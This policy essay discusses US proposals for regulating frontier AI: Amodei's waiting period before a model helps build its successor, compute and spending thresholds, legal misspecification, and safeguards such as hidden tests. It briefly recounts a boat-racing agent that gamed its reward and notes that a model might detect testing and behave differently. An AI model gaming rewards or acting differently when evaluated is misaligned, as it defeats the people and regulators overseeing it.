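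The AI Futures Project also believes that the US government could require pacing with almost no preparation. Commenters on its post objected that no statute mentions how companies divide their compute, and that writing a regulation normally takes 12 to 24 months. The Commerce Department acted much faster when it blocked two Anthropic models in June. But blocking two named models is simpler, and more likely to survive in court, than spending years controlling how every developer uses its compute.

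### A wait before a model helps build its successor

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a law that also combines simple rules with judgement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced models.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's proposed "speed limit" on AI is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Hot Air, a blog hostile to the plan, says in its summary, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), that an agency could lengthen the period and that there would probably be narrow exceptions for alignment, security and safety work.

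A 90-day wait would not delay the next model by 90 days, because researchers could keep working with the previous one. Suppose they need N days to build the next model with the old model's help, and the new model would make them s times as fast. After a wait of W days, the remaining work takes (N − W)/s days. As long as W is shorter than N, the wait adds

delay = W × (1 − 1/s)

If the new model doubles researchers' speed, a 60-day wait delays their work by 30 days and a 90-day wait delays it by 45. If the model makes them ten times as fast, a 90-day wait delays their work by 81 days. The rule therefore has the most effect when AI contributes most to research, which is when Amodei most wants it to work.

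Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the wait on itself, which would add only a week of delay if the new model doubled researchers' speed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate, even on the optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off. Six such waits total 84 days, and the actual delay would be shorter. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI considers even the proposed legal minimum too short, according to Common Dreams (2026). In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China, because making the risk very small would take many years. A longer wait would partly answer these objections, but a regulator would still have to check whether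 companies were obeying it.

A 60-day wait is easy to count once everyone agrees when it starts, but companies keep refining a model after its main training, so the end of training is partly a matter of definition. If a company declared training finished on 1 January but kept improving the model until 1 March, the wait would end on 2 March, one day after the model reached its final form. A law could instead start the wait when the company gives the regulator a digital fingerprint of the finished model. Any later change would alter the fingerprint, so the law would also have to say which changes were large enough to restart the wait.

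The regulator would also need to know which models the rule covers. Amodei's wait applies to a model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones, so someone has to measure the improvement. A company might also use the new model to train a smaller one and give that to its researchers. Unless the rule covered such smaller models, the company could obey it and still get much of the new model's benefit.

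The exception for safety work is the hardest part to check. A model that finds errors in the code for a safety experiment can also find them in the code for training its successor. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic itself decides which jobs count as safety work in its 14-day trial, and that Amodei does not mention anyone checking a record of which jobs used the new model. Embedded evaluators could read such records under the proposed law, but they would need enough expertise to judge the unclear cases.

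The AI Futures Project's publication rule could reduce doubtful cases. A company could use its new model for safety research during the wait only if it published the results, so it would gain less by labelling other research as safety work. The rule would not help with security work, since publishing details of a company's defences could help attackers.

Amodei's fifth element requires much more of the government. As Hot Air describes it, an agency such as the federal testing centre CAISSI would set capability thresholds, decide what safety and security measures models above them need, and block training or release if a company did not meet those requirements. Amodei prefers this to capping compute. A small office might manage the waiting period if it had access to company records, but CAISSI could hardly run the rest on its current $10 million a year.

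Companies' support for such a law is also uncertain. Common Dreams quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who agrees with many of Amodei's ideas but notes that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill. That draft, from October, would have let the government block models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes that the government prepare to slow AI research, but do so only if automated research crosses a threshold for severe risk. The government would then encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to serving customers. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, sets out IFP's conditions for acting before then, including that a policy should have few downsides if the feared risks never appear and should not create a regulator that someone is likely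 to misuse. This plan gives the government time to hire experts, but the government would need some immediately to set the threshold and notice when companies cross it.

### Which developers and models to cover

A regulator that can examine only a few companies has to decide where to start. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the law cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. A modern AI system can combine several models with other software, and its abilities also depend on how much computing power it uses when running, so the training compute of any one model leaves out much of what makes the system dangerous. The paper compares AI with finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly and American law often regulates the company.

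Spending is a convenient way to identify such companies. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) describes development cost as a compelling measure for the same reasons as compute, including that outsiders can verify it. The law still needs precise accounting rules. Suppose a developer pays $4 billion this year for chips that will last five years. Its spending for the year is $4 billion if the law counts cash payments, but $800 million if the law spreads the cost evenly over five years, so a $1 billion threshold would cover the developer only under the first method. A financial auditor can apply either method without knowing anything about AI.

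Like any size threshold, a spending trigger misses small developers with dangerous models. But it would cover a large company that trains very capable models with relatively little compute, as Anthropic seems to have done below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

Bommasani and colleagues compare thresholds based on the developer, the cost of building a model, the model itself and its effects after release, such as how many people use it. They conclude that lawmakers should first decide on a policy's purpose and then choose a threshold that suits it. One law could therefore use different thresholds for different duties.

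| Basis of the threshold | A duty it suits | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's size or spending | Company-wide security and audits | Small developers can build dangerous models |
| Training compute | Early notice to the regulator | Efficient developers can stay below it |
| Test results | Safeguards against a particular skill | Someone has to run and interpret the tests |
| Number of users | Reporting harm after release | A single malicious user may be enough |

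Setting a separate threshold for each duty makes a law more accurate but harder to follow. The same company might have to report accidents but not undergo audits, and then become subject to testing rules halfway through a project. An agency with few staff may do better with two well-chosen thresholds than with one for every duty.

Pistillo and colleagues defend compute as a first filter because it can identify potentially dangerous systems without burdening small companies, universities and individual researchers.

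The trouble with any first filter is that later examiners never see what it misses. If a compute threshold catches 80% of dangerous models and examiners recognise 90% of those, the system finds

0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

Perfect examiners would raise this only to 80%. Keeping the same examiners but lowering the threshold until it caught 95% would raise the figure to about 86%, provided that the extra cases didn't overwhelm the examiners. A government with competent examiners should therefore choose a low threshold and accept more false alarms.

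### When a rule stops serving its purpose

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, published by the Institute for Law and AI, uses "misspecification", a term from AI research, to describe what happens when a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI wanted an AI agent to win a boat-racing game but rewarded it for scoring points. It learned to drive in circles, collecting points while it crashed into other boats and sometimes caught fire.

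AI researchers distinguish between the goal a system's designers intended, the goal they wrote down, and the goal the system's behaviour reveals. The article similarly distinguishes between a law's purpose, its wording, and its effects once officials and courts apply it. A law is misspecified when its effects fail to serve its purpose. If the wording is at fault, better enforcement won't help and may make things worse.

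The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned countries from placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full orbit, so they were technically never "in orbit". They could have reached the United States while avoiding its early warning system. The United States improved that system, and in 1979 the two countries agreed to ban such missiles explicitly.

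An American computer crime law had the opposite fault. It prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization". Read literally, this could make it a crime to share a password with a spouse or check social media at work against company policy. Courts narrowed the law only after prosecutors had charged several people for such conduct. A federal appeals court warned that criminalizing something so common but rarely prosecuting it invites arbitrary enforcement. A simple rule that nearly everyone breaks can therefore give officials as much discretion as a vague one, which weakens the argument that simple rules protect companies from a malicious government.

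The article recommends that lawmakers use as few proxies as possible, review and update rules often, and state each rule's purpose in its text. A regulator without experts will find it hard to limit its use of proxies, because it chose them to avoid case-by-case judgement. Stating the purpose takes little effort and gives later reviewers something to compare the results with. It can also help a court interpret an unclear word, but it may not stop a court from applying a clear definition that turns out to be wrong. In the case about the early MP3 player, the court recognised that its decision would leave the law on home recording with little effect, and followed the plain wording anyway. Because courts may do this, someone needs the power to change the text.

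### Safeguards for a rule based on a proxy

Lawmakers can add several safeguards to a threshold. Each makes a particular failure less likely, and most require some expertise of their own.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Capacity it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Broad trigger with light duties | Missing dangerous models near the threshold | Clerks to handle reports, and experts to follow up a few |
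| Several measures at once | Gaming or blind spots in one measure | Reliable data for each measure |
| Hidden or refreshed tests | Training a model to pass a known test | Test writers, secure storage and access to models |
| Power to designate models below the line | Unusual models that the threshold misses | Investigators, good sources and expert judgement |
| Scheduled revision and expiry | Thresholds that go out of date | A small expert group and someone with authority to act |

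A broad trigger is affordable only if the first duty it imposes is inexpensive to meet. If a low threshold catches 200 harmless developers, requiring a $5,000 notice from each costs $1 million in total, while requiring a $2 million audit of each costs $400 million. Hot Air repeats the objection that the 10²⁵ threshold in Anthropic's draft bill is too low because today's frontier models use about 100 times as much compute. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ makes that comparison doubtful, but the objection would still matter if the law required every developer above 10²⁵ to pay for an audit.

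Using several measures helps only if the law combines them sensibly. Suppose a compute threshold flags 80% of dangerous models and a capability test flags 70%. Each also flags 10% of harmless models, and their errors are independent.

| The law covers a model if | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models caught |
|---|---|---|
| It exceeds either threshold | 94% | 19% |
| It exceeds both thresholds | 56% | 1% |

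A rule that applies when a model crosses either of two thresholds suits a trigger for closer examination. A rule that applies only when both are crossed resembles the original American chip controls, which Nvidia avoided by changing one of the two measurements. The same model may escape both measures for the same reason, so adding a second measure will usually help less than it would if the two failed independently.

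Hidden tests make it harder to train a model on the answers, but a company that fails one cannot check whether the questions were faulty. To make this fairer, the regulator could let a second qualified evaluator inspect and repeat the test, if one is available. When the regulator replaces old questions, it has to keep some of them for a while so it can determine whether a higher score reflects a more capable model or an easier test. Secrecy and new questions will help little if a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result.

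The power to designate models below a threshold is useful only if officials can identify the dangerous ones. Suppose 4 of 200 models below the threshold are dangerous. A regulator that picks 10 at random and examines them perfectly has about a 19% chance of finding at least one of the four. Tips from employees and outside researchers, or a short list of warning signs such as training on biological data, would probably work better than random selection. The law should also let companies challenge a designation, because the power gives officials the discretion that a threshold is meant to limit.

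Lawmakers could adopt a formula that lowers a compute threshold each year as algorithms improve. They would not have to pass a new law for each change, but the formula could be wrong. If it was based on sixfold annual growth in algorithmic efficiency but actual growth was threefold, the threshold would be four times too low after two years. An expert group would need to check the formula against new models and have authority to correct it.

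An expiry date forces lawmakers to reconsider a rule that may no longer work, but if they cannot agree on a replacement, even a useful rule disappears. They could decide in advance that, if the deadline passes without a replacement, the old rule stays in force and the regulator gains temporary power to change its threshold. Companies that wanted a different rule would then have less reason to block a new law and wait for the old one to lapse.
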